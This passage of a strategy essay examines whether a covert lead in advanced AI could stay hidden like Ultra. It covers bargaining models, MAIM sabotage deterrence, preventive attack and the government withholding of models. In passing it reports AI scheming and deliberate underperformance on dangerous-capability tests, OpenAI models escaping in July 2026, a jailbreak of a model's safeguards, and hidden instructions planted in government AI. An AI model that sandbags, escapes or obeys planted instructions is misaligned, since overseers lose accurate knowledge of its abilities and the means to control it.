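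If B doesn't know that A is getting stronger, it has no such reason to attack. Iraq's nuclear programme is an example. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had openly bought from France. Iraq then did much of its nuclear work in secret, and no foreign power bombed the hidden enrichment plants until the Gulf War in 1991, which began because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. Secrecy probably saved Iraq from another raid like Osirak. It also let Iraq get closer to a bomb, which might have led to a much worse war later.

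But secrecy protects a country in this way only if its rivals aren't suspicious. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) finds that peace prevails when everyone can see military investments perfectly, because the threat of a preventive attack, one made to stop a rival from becoming stronger, deters countries from making dangerous investments. When investments can stay hidden, a country may be tempted to build up its strength secretly and present its rivals with the result. Its rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence of a buildup.

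Such an attack can be rational even if the suspicion is probably wrong. Suppose B holds half of the territory, a share worth 0.50, and will keep it if A is not secretly arming. If A is arming, B's share will fall to 0.25. A preventive war is worth 0.40 to B, so B should attack if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that A is arming. If striking first raised B's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, the war would be worth 0.45, and B should attack if it thinks the chance is above 20 percent. Of the countries that B thought had a 20 percent chance of arming, four out of five would not be arming. Debs and Monteiro draw a similar conclusion from their model, in which more effective preventive wars are more likely to be fought against countries that aren't arming.

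Secrecy also stops countries from negotiating over the hidden advantage itself, which could otherwise prevent a war. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that shifts in power never lead to war if both sides have complete information and can negotiate over the sources of their power. A rising country might give up a weapons programme, for example, or agree to a demilitarised zone, but it can't trade away a programme that it denies having.

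### Arms races and good intelligence

A rival has no reason to build weapons against an advantage it doesn't know about. The Soviet Union might have felt less need for longer-range missiles if John Walker had not told it how well the Americans could follow its submarines. But a country that expects its rival to have hidden advantages may arm against ones that don't exist, as the United States did during the "bomber gap" of the 1950s.

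Better intelligence can remove such fears. In the late 1950s some American forecasters expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. By September 1961 photographs from the first American spy satellites had helped intelligence agencies reduce their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. American leaders then had much less reason to fear a surprise attack, or to consider launching one out of fear. The lower estimate did not stop the arms race, and the United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

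Secretly reading a rival's messages can also help negotiators reach a deal. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Japan wanted seven tons of battleships for every ten that the United States had. American codebreakers read instructions from Tokyo that allowed its delegates to accept six. The Americans held out for six, and Japan agreed.

In Fearon's model, a country that doesn't know how much its rival will concede may risk war by asking for too much. Suppose the most country B will concede is either 0.52 or 0.70, with equal probability, and war is worth 0.40 to country A. If A asks for 0.52, B will certainly agree. If A asks for 0.70, B is equally likely to agree or fight. A will take that gamble because it gets 0.55 on average. If A can read B's messages, it can ask for exactly as much as B will concede and get 0.61 on average without war.

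Japan's excellent intelligence in 1904 made war more likely, because it helped Japan plan an attack. A country that knows how much a rival will concede can bargain better, but it may be tempted to fight if it also learns where the rival is weak. Codebreakers could easily learn both from the same messages, so a government's good intelligence is reassuring only if that government is fairly content with what it has.

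### How the danger depends on suspicion

The arguments conflict less once we separate cases by what the rival suspects. The table uses the earlier example, in which each side loses 0.1 by fighting. In the two rows where B is suspicious, it thinks A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 50 or 75 percent, and learns nothing more from A's demands.

| A's edge | A's true chance of winning | Chance B believes A has | Least A will accept | Most B will concede |
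|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuspected | 75% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Suspected | 75% | 62.5% | 0.65 | 0.725 |
| Falsely suspected | 50% | 62.5% | 0.40 | 0.725 |
| Suddenly exposed but not yet countered | 75% | 75% | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Only an advantage that the other side doesn't suspect rules out a deal by itself. In the other cases a deal is possible, and the danger comes mainly from what either side expects to happen next. The table can't show how likely war is. Gartzke's earlier article *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads.

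If B suspects nothing, only A has a new reason to attack. If they divide the territory equally, A has 0.50 in peace and could expect 0.65 from war. If A already has 0.65 or more, it has nothing to gain by fighting. The theory therefore points towards war when the side with the hidden advantage badly wants change, and towards peace when it is satisfied. Japan in 1904 and China in 1950 both wanted change badly enough to fight for it, but they are a biased sample, because historians are much more likely to learn of a hidden advantage if it was used in a war than if its owner stayed at peace and kept it secret.

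A suspicious B should offer more. In this example, a 20 percent suspicion is just enough to make a deal possible. B can also prepare for trouble without attacking. *Hedging for Better Bets* models countries that are unsure whether their interests conflict. It finds that limited containment can make a rising country's cooperation more informative, which can dissuade a declining country from starting a preventive war even when the shift in power is large. American policy toward China supports the more hopeful view. In 1963 and 1964, American officials knew that China was working on a bomb and considered attacking its nuclear facilities, but decided against it.

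An AI advantage could be harder to contain if it grew very quickly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's model to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that the race carries a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because the country about to win could not credibly promise to restrain itself afterwards. This argument depends on the rival noticing the race. A rival that is alarmed but unsure may attack on weak evidence, according to Debs and Monteiro's model.

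A false suspicion can help the suspected country bargain. In the table, B would concede up to 0.725 to a country that would accept 0.40. That gives A a reason to encourage the mistake, but the suspicion could also provoke a preventive attack. Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their example. American leaders had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam, so we can't tell how much the false suspicion contributed to the decision. The supposed bomber and missile gaps didn't exist either, and belief in them led to more weapons but not to war. The Soviet Union had its own nuclear weapons by then, so a preventive attack would have been far more dangerous for the United States than invading Iraq was.

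If A's advantage is suddenly exposed, B learns the truth and should be willing to concede more. But if B can soon remove the weakness, A may want to attack while it still can, and B may want to strike before A does. Fearon shows that no peaceful deal is stable if striking first instead of second improves a country's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war, which are 20 percentage points in this example. He doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever been enough to cause a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly valued striking first, they worried about it only late in the crisis. He thinks such fears more often make other disputes harder to settle.

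In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria had secretly built a nuclear reactor in its eastern desert, and bombed it that September. Syria did not retaliate. Israel did not publicly admit the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria to pretend nothing important had happened. The discovery led to a preventive attack but not a wider war, perhaps because Israel was much stronger and both governments preferred to keep quiet.

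There is more evidence about exposed computer intrusions. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes how a country might mistake spying for preparations to attack, and strike first. But it also reports that studies using historical data, surveys and simulations have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. Healey and Jervis (2020) warn against expecting the same effect in every situation, and argue for asking which outcome is more likely under which political circumstances. The United States did not respond with force when it discovered SolarWinds or Volt Typhoon, but neither discovery came during a military crisis. A government that found an intruder in its nuclear command system while enemy forces were mobilising would have much less time to work out what the intruder was doing.

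## A covert lead in superhuman AI

Suppose a company or state has AI that does most intellectual work better than the best human experts, while its rivals think its AI is much weaker. If it used this AI internally to develop better AI, its lead could grow while staying hidden.

Nobody outside the leading developers can rule out that this is already happening. Public evidence suggests that developers usually keep their best models to themselves for months rather than years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a few months could matter much more than they used to.

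### How a lead could stay inside a company

A developer short of good researchers might earn more by using a model that can do their work than by selling it. Selling it would also let competitors use it to catch up. In the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect these incentives to push companies towards keeping their best systems internal. They quote a comparison between the resulting head start and the one wartime codebreakers gained.

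They worry most about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and each new system speeds it up further. They think outsiders might see no warning signs, because the improvements could come almost entirely from software running on chips the company already has. But if better AI also requires much larger experiments, the company will have to slow down or buy more chips, and rivals may notice the purchases.

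*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers why and how a company might keep an intelligence explosion secret. The company might fear that its government would shut the project down or take it over, that competitors would race harder, or that a foreign state would steal the model. To keep the secret, the company could have a few scientists direct thousands of AI workers, record everything the AIs wrote, and erase their memories. It could move its junior researchers to other projects, since a wave of departures would look suspicious.

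Using AI workers would greatly reduce the number of people who could leak the secret. But the AI workers could also expose it by escaping, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

An employee who tried to raise the alarm might not be believed, because people have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. A reader of the post suggested that a company could make this worse by spreading false leaks until everyone stopped listening. The post concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible.

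In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, an American company automates more and more of its own research. Only a small group at the company, a few dozen American officials and the Chinese spies who have infiltrated it know how capable its internal model is. China soon steals the model. The secrecy around the atomic bomb failed in much the same way.

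A government could also run the project itself. In November 2024 the congressional commission on China recommended that the United States fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. A state project would not need customers or investors, and the state could prosecute anyone who revealed its secrets. But the project would be a more obvious target for foreign spies than one company among several.

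A developer might even be unaware of its own lead. Stix and colleagues discuss "scheming", in which an AI system appears to cooperate while pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Such a system might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, causing the developer to underestimate it. Researchers had already seen clumsy versions of scheming in controlled experiments by 2025.

### What is hidden now

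Developers have held other models besides GPT-4 for months before release. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. Stix and colleagues collected these examples but found little other evidence, because companies disclose little about what they use internally.

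None of these delays was clearly an attempt to gain a secret advantage. OpenAI used the Voice Engine delay partly for safety research. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had released Fable 5 to the public by June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes Fable as having the same underlying capabilities as Mythos with more safeguards. Competition probably helps keep such delays short.

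Internal models seem to be becoming more useful for AI research, according to the companies' own figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed, unaided, about 46 percent of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

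These numbers don't show how much faster the research is going. Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models, and AI can lead a piece of work without doing all of it. Even if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). OpenAI's agents also performed unevenly, succeeding at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

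The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 reports that all the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research, and the company can measure that speedup much better than they can.

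Estimates of the American lead over China have a similar weakness. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The 90-day estimate that Reuters reported in December 2026 is shorter than any of those gaps. Axios had called the lead "real but shrinking" in June, when a ranking put GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the running cost.

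These comparisons mostly cover released models, so they could be badly wrong about the best models each country has. Suppose American companies' released models are three months ahead of Chinese ones. If American internal models are six months ahead of American released models, and Chinese internal models are only one month ahead of Chinese released models, the true American lead is eight months (3 + 6 − 1). If the internal gaps are reversed, China is two months ahead.

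### Government review of unreleased models

Most rules on AI have little effect until a company releases a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments and the public lack basic information about what companies use internally. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed laws and found that many define "deploy" broadly enough to include internal use. Colorado's AI law, for example, defines the word as using a high-risk system. This is their interpretation, though, and regulators may not share it. California's law on large developers is more explicit and requires them to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

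The US government began to see much more in 2026. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models and said that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the directive covered even the company's foreign employees, and that complying meant disabling both models for every customer.

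The company understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government later let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos, and access to both models returned at the start of July. According to Bove, Anthropic said it would give federal authorities future models to test before release.

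OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that companies can hardly treat such requests as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a liberal think tank that often criticises the administration, but the sequence of events supports its point.

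The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos showed how a government could create a hidden lead. It didn't reveal an existing one, because the models were already in use when the government stepped in. But if a government blocks a model's release without also forbidding internal use, the company can keep working with the model while everyone else has something weaker.

This may already have happened. VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name them, and if "several" includes Fable and Mythos, there may be few others. He also did not say what happened to the rejected models or why officials keep this part of their work secret.

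The NSA has said openly that it wants more access to AI models. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August that the agency had a key role in the voluntary testing programme, though its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The administration reportedly finished the framework that month but did not publish it. Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's article, notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers or whether a company in the programme may share a model with a foreign government.

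This kind of review makes it harder for a company to hide a lead from Washington, at least if the company submits its best model, and easier for Washington to hide a lead from China. It also gives companies a reason to conceal their best work from everyone. Axios suggested in June that fear of further intervention might make them wary of showing it.

### What a three-month lead is worth

AI methods usually improve threefold each year. At that pace, a developer three months ahead can do about 1.3 times as much with the same chips (3<sup>0.25</sup>). A rival could make up for that by using about a third more chips.

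If AI made research ten times as fast, which nobody has shown to be true of any developer today, three months of research would bring as much progress as two and a half years at the usual pace. The developer could then do about 16 times as much with the same chips (3<sup>2.5</sup>).

| Speed of research | Usual time for three months' progress | Gain from the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| Usual speed | 3 months | 1.3 times |
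| Twice as fast | 6 months | 1.7 times |
| Three times as fast | 9 months | 2.3 times |
| Ten times as fast | 2.5 years | 16 times |

A rival who didn't know about the speed-up would expect the 1.3-fold gain and underestimate the developer's efficiency by a factor of about 12. The rival might be only three months behind, but the gap between the two sides during that time would be much larger than a three-month lag normally implies.

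In a similar example, Stix and colleagues assume that an AI system triples the rate of progress, which they take to mean a ninefold gain each year instead of a threefold one. This is slightly inconsistent, because a ninefold gain equals two years of progress at the usual rate, so research is only going twice as fast. At three times the usual speed, the gain would be 27-fold, and a normal year's progress would take four months instead of the six they calculate.

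A tenfold speed-up would be hard to achieve because AI would have to speed up nearly every part of the work. If a quarter of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, doing everything else instantly makes the project only four times as fast. AI could shorten that wait by choosing better experiments or predicting their results. Still, a developer whose AI writes code ten times as fast as people should not expect its research to go ten times as fast. Greater efficiency also doesn't translate directly into military or economic power, so 16 times the efficiency may bring much less than 16 times the advantage.

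### What the holder could do unseen

The easiest uses to hide are those that happen entirely on the holder's own computers.

| Use of the AI | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|
| Developing better AI | Little at first, then unusually good or cheap products |
| Defending its own networks | Fewer successful break-ins |
| Testing war plans | Nothing until forces act on the plans |
| Analysing intelligence it already has | Decisions that seem too well informed |
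| Designing weapons or drugs | Tests, trials, purchases and factories |
| Trading or entering new markets | Profits that competitors can't explain |

A secret efficiency improvement could help a company hide AI research in a data centre that also serves customers. Outsiders might try to detect such research by estimating how many chips the customers need and asking what the rest are doing. If they think customers need 600,000 of the company's million chips, but a secret improvement has cut that to 200,000, the company has 400,000 more chips for hidden work than they realise. The forum post similarly notes that a company well ahead could sell small, cheap models that still matched its competitors' best.

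Cyber defence would also leave few traces. A government could use its AI to find flaws in its own military software and fix them quietly. A foreign spy who lost access to a network would probably blame a routine update. Thousands of good fixes to commercial software from one source would attract more attention.

Military planners could have a model play the enemy commander thousands of times to find a plan's weak points. Intelligence analysts could use it to search years of intercepted messages and satellite photographs for connections they had missed. As with Ultra, the rival would learn nothing until the state with the model acted on the results.

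Physical weapons would be harder to hide. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, gives a hypothetical example in which AI has made research on detecting submarines ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at the old rate, and the missile submarines that the United States and its rivals rely on for retaliation might no longer be safe. A country would still have to build the sensors and test them at sea, which takes ships, crews and time. A rival might notice the trials but not learn how well they had gone.

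### Deterring AI projects with sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter one another from seeking a dominant lead in AI. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would threaten to sabotage the project, because it could not accept the risk that the rival would dominate it or lose control of the AI. Each state would expect rivals to respond to its own project in the same way, so none would seek a dominant lead.

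Sabotage could begin with hidden interference in training and escalate to open cyberattacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also lists attacks on data centres and chip supplies among the extreme options. It concludes that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to sabotage it.

A simple example shows how much visibility deterrence might need. Suppose success is worth 10 to a state and an attempt that its rival sabotages costs it 5. If *d* is the chance that the rival notices and stops the project in time, an attempt is worth

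10(1 − d) − 5d = 10 − 15d

This is positive whenever *d* is below two-thirds, so the threat deters the state only if the rival has at least a 67 percent chance of stopping the project. The state may also fear that the rival has a secret project of its own. If holding back carries a 30 percent chance of losing 10 to that project, and making the attempt would remove that danger, the threat works only when *d* is above about 87 percent. Poor visibility therefore weakens deterrence both by making a secret project more likely to succeed and by making restraint feel more dangerous.

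AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the proposal underestimates this difficulty. The objection is strong, because satellites can show data centres but not what is running in them, and the decisive progress might be a new method rather than a new building. Progress might also be too fast for a rival to respond. If the dangerous period lasts three months, a rival that needs two months to become confident and another to prepare has no time left to act.

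Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since a country knows when it has been attacked with nuclear weapons, and that AI research has no obvious equivalent. States might agree to forbid fully automated AI research, for example, but then argue for months about whether a company that still had a few people checking the work had crossed the line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares the proposal with the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and finds that it falls short in its current form.

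Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected rivals to use spies and hackers as well as watch from space, and they recommended that states give one another more information about data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue again that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance. If they are right, states will be tempted to sabotage one another's projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, so it makes sense to prepare by agreeing on rules and limits.

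This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that rejecting MAIM would prevent sabotage. It is a weaker answer to a covert lead, because a state can't react to progress it hasn't noticed. Spying could help a great deal, especially while developers' security is poor. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a December *Financial Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI were still vulnerable to state hackers. By MAIM's logic, that weakness is partly reassuring, because it lets a rival see what the labs are doing and interfere.

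But companies and governments have many other reasons to improve security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if large projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the threat would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. A leader might hesitate to bomb another nuclear power's data centre over an uncertain report about its software, and the rival might count on that hesitation.

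The cyberattacks are also clandestine capabilities, which makes them hard to use as a threat. If a state keeps its access secret and spoils a rival's training run, the rival may blame a programming error and try again. That could delay the project, but it wouldn't deter anyone.

### Preventive attack and wonder weapons

A state that noticed a rival's lead might attack before the rival could use it. According to *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a 2025 RAND paper, leaders would do this only if they believed that advanced AI was going to change the balance of power greatly, that an attack could stop or delay it, and that the costs would be bearable. A covert lead affects all of these judgements, because leaders who can't see a project can't tell how dangerous it is or whether they have hit the right target.

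If an attack delayed the leading country by six months without slowing the attacker, an attacker three months behind would come out three months ahead, but one a year behind would still be six months behind. So a close competitor may have more reason to attack than a distant one, at least if it expects to build superhuman AI itself. A distant competitor might attack anyway to gain time for negotiation. Either attack could cause less delay than hoped, because destroying a data centre doesn't destroy the methods its owner has learned or the copies of a model stored elsewhere.

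In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd consider a more sudden danger, that AI might give the first country to develop it a "wonder weapon", a new capability that brings a decisive military advantage. Their example is a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's networks that its first cyberattack could leave the enemy unable to respond in kind. They think governments should prepare for this possibility but don't claim that it is likely.

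If a hidden project produced a wonder weapon, its victim would have had no chance to attack first. The danger would come from the owner, who might want to use the weapon before the victim fixed the flaws it exploited. But the owner would have to trust a weapon it could never fully test on the real target. Even a perfect first cyberattack might not win a war, because disabling a country's computers would leave its soldiers and perhaps its nuclear weapons intact.

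### Hiding a lead at home

A company that hides a lead from its own government faces different risks than a state that hides one from a rival. Its government can demand documents, question employees and inspect buildings, which a foreign rival can't do openly. But those powers help only if officials know what to ask for. A foreign intelligence agency that is already reading the company's messages might learn of the lead before the company's own government does.

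A state project could use strict classification and secure sites to hide more effectively from foreigners, but these measures would also hide it from most legislators, judges and journalists. According to the forum post, even some important government decision-makers would probably not be well informed about a secret national project unless there were a deliberate effort to inform them.

This secrecy could help a small group seize power at home. Taking over a government usually requires many soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom may refuse or warn others. Stix and colleagues describe how an executive with a few trusted researchers might instead use an internal AI system to manipulate public opinion, break into automated military systems, or hide instructions in government AI so that it would obey them in a crisis.

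The group would need a large enough lead over the institutions that could stop it, but it would not need to be far ahead of foreign rivals. Congress might not know about a lead that Chinese intelligence had already discovered. Political leaders could also abuse hidden access. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives one party the newest models before an election, but cites no evidence that this has happened.

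Seizing power this way would be much harder while people still control most weapons and can refuse orders. The danger grows as armed forces and governments hand more of their work to AI systems that only a few people understand.

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies share information about their internal systems with selected employees and government agencies, and create a board to oversee the systems' use. Wider sharing makes a leak to foreign spies more likely. Choosing people who answer to different authorities would help, because a legislative committee and an independent testing body together offer more protection than twenty officials who all report to the same leader.

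### Reasons to doubt that a covert lead would matter

Many organisations are slow to use new technology even when it works. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military would depend mainly on how well the military absorbed it. He compared the problem to setting a feast before someone whose jaw is wired shut. Secrecy would probably make this worse, because officers can't train with a system they aren't allowed to know about. Slow adoption is much less of a problem for an AI developer that uses its own model to do research, since its staff already know how to work with such models.

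Competitors also copy quickly. Keeping a model internal protects it from distillation, but rivals can still steal it, hire people who worked on it or make the same discoveries. A commenter on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that cheap models can already do much of the work that expensive ones do, which limits the value of extra intelligence. That seems true of answering customers' emails, but much less true of finding a flaw that nobody else can find.

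Money may be the biggest obstacle to keeping a lead secret for a private company. Investors like to see customers and growing revenue, and a successful public product helps to attract staff. Customer interactions may also help train better models. The post's guess is that an intelligence explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion, which is the middle of a range from $70 million to $2 trillion. A large developer could easily pay the lower end, but the upper end would probably require a government.

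A company could sell weaker models to pay for the hidden one, or let a few investment firms use a limited version. But if its closest competitor is three months behind, a company that withholds its best model for three months gives up the whole period in which it would have had the best product on the market. Withholding the model makes commercial sense only if it is already speeding up the company's research enough to earn back the lost sales, or if a government is paying.

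## Where the comparison with Ultra fails

Anyone who cites Ultra as evidence about AI is arguing that AI leads share the features that kept Ultra hidden and useful, so they can stay hidden and useful too.

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how this sort of reasoning shaped American decisions about Vietnam. In 1965 many of President Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam with Korea, where American troops had saved a non-communist south from a communist north. George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected that South Korea, unlike South Vietnam, had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion. His objection was good because those differences helped explain why the intervention in Korea had worked.

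Differences alone don't refute a comparison, since no two events are identical. USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* quotes the historian David Hackett Fischer's remark that a perfect analogy is a contradiction in terms. The differences between Ultra and a hidden AI advantage that matter here are those involving what kept Ultra secret and what made it valuable.

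People can also choose the historical case that suits them. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that those who use historical analogies have usually made up their minds already. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas in AI would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind. Someone who wants to show that AI secrets will last can cite Ultra instead.

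In *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age*, Laird (2026) compares Bletchley with AI. He stresses that the two sides kept adapting to each other, and expects that no side will keep a monopoly on today's AI advantages for long. He may be right about AI, but Bletchley is odd evidence for it, because Germany adjusted Enigma many times and never ended the British advantage. Laird is more convincing when he warns against thinking that a single secret capability can win a war.

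In 1986, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a more careful procedure, which they hoped would slow the "plunge toward action", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Officials would first separate what they know about the present from what is unclear and what they presume, and then list how the present resembles the past and how it differs. We know that AI developers have unreleased models. It is unclear how much better those models are, and anyone who expects such a lead to stay hidden presumes that rivals won't find out. Ultra makes that presumption feel safer than it is, because we know that Germany didn't find out during the war.

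### Testing the features

Six features probably helped Ultra most. The British collected messages without leaving a trace, from one main enemy that kept using the same system. The product was narrow enough to disguise. A state had a monopoly on it, and its staff worked under wartime discipline. The enemy was also unlikely to find the same method and use it in return. An AI advantage could be a break in a cipher, a store of software flaws, or a general lead over a rival's AI at most tasks. These three kinds of advantage share Ultra's features to very different degrees.

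**Collection without a trace.** German radio signals reached British aerials whether or not anyone was listening. A modern cipher break comes close to this, but much of today's traffic travels through cables. The eavesdropper then needs access to a cable or to a company that runs one, and somebody might find the tap. An attacker using a software flaw normally has to send something to the target's computer, where a defender may record it. A general lead in AI is not a collection method, and its owner can use it internally without touching a rival's systems, but it needs chips and electricity that the rival may be able to count.

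**One victim with a fixed system.** Germany changed its keys daily and its rotors occasionally, but it kept the same basic machine, which Britain didn't depend on. The mathematics behind a widely used cipher is just as fixed, but the codebreaker's own country probably relies on it too. Software changes constantly, and a programmer may accidentally remove a flaw while rewriting the code around it. AI also helps defenders look for old flaws. In an August 2026 letter quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the signatories wrote that AI was already helping to fix weaknesses that had "accumulated for years". A general lead in AI has no fixed target at all. The world's best model in January may be ordinary by December, whereas a decrypt was accurate however good Germany's own codebreakers became.

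**A narrow product.** Most decrypts supplied facts, such as a ship's position or a shortage of fuel, and a single reconnaissance flight could explain how the British knew them. Facts from intercepted messages can be explained in similar ways today. An agency that uses a software flaw to steal documents can attribute them to an informant, but if it uses the flaw to shut down a power station, that is hard to pass off as ordinary intelligence work. A general lead in AI produces results in so many fields that the country holding it would need a separate cover story for each.

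The British state had a monopoly on Ultra, since nobody in wartime Britain could have built bombes privately and sold the decrypts. In 2026 private companies found the weaknesses in current encryption, and they had already published other attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. Neither attack affects a system in use, so publishing them did little harm, but an intelligence agency would probably have kept both secret. A government can regain some control over cryptography by restricting a few companies. It has much less hope of controlling knowledge of software flaws, which thousands of people look for, or a general lead in AI, since companies develop AI to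 sell it.

AI companies would find it hard to match Bletchley's wartime discipline, partly because they have investors to persuade and Bletchley had none. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing quickly while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. Both efforts encourage a company to talk about what its models can do. OpenAI had just announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, even though it planned to limit the most powerful of those abilities to trusted testers at first. An intelligence agency that had broken a cipher or found a few software flaws could come much closer to Bletchley's discipline.

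**A rival is more likely to find and use an AI developer's method than Germany was to find and use Britain's.** German codebreakers would have gained little from learning how the bombes worked, because the bombes attacked Enigma and British forces used Typex. AI developers use similar models for similar purposes, so whatever works for one will usually work for the others.

They may also find it at almost the same time. Scientific American reports that two teams submitted papers on the same day in 2026 proving the same result in quantum cryptography, and that both credited OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, neither team knew about the other. One used a system in which AI models proposed and criticised solutions, while on the other a doctoral student directed the model himself in two-hour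 stretches. Both teams had heard about the problem at a talk earlier that month, which makes the coincidence less remarkable. But it suggests that once a good enough model is on sale, knowing which question to ask may be scarcer than the ability to answer it.

The owner of an unreleased model has more protection, since a rival needs a comparable model first, but only until one is on sale. The British did not face this risk, because there was no public version of the bombe. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who in July welcomed AI as a "massive new public cryptanalysis capability" because it had arrived while people were still choosing new encryption standards.

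| Feature of Ultra | Cipher break | Store of software flaws | General lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves no trace | Mostly | Rarely | Only in internal use |
| One victim with a fixed system | Fixed, but shared with the owner | No | No |
| Narrow product, easy to disguise | Yes | Partly | No |
| State monopoly | Partly | No | No |
| Wartime discipline | Possible in an agency | Possible in an agency | Unlikely in a company |
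| Rival unlikely to find it and use it in return | Doubtful | No | No |

The comparison with Ultra therefore fits a cipher break best, a store of flaws less well and a general lead worst. These ratings are rough, and some features matter more than others. For example, a state could impose better discipline on an AI project, but it could do little to stop a rival from making the same discovery.

A general lead also needs secrecy less than Ultra did, because a rival that learns of it still has to catch up. So the weakness of the comparison is a reason to doubt that a general lead would stay hidden for long, but not that it would still be valuable once rivals knew about it.

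### The secrets that nobody compares with AI

All of this assumes that Ultra's features explain its success. Luck may have mattered too, and its role is hard to judge from a case that became famous because it succeeded. Britain and the United States had earlier codebreaking secrets that ended much worse.

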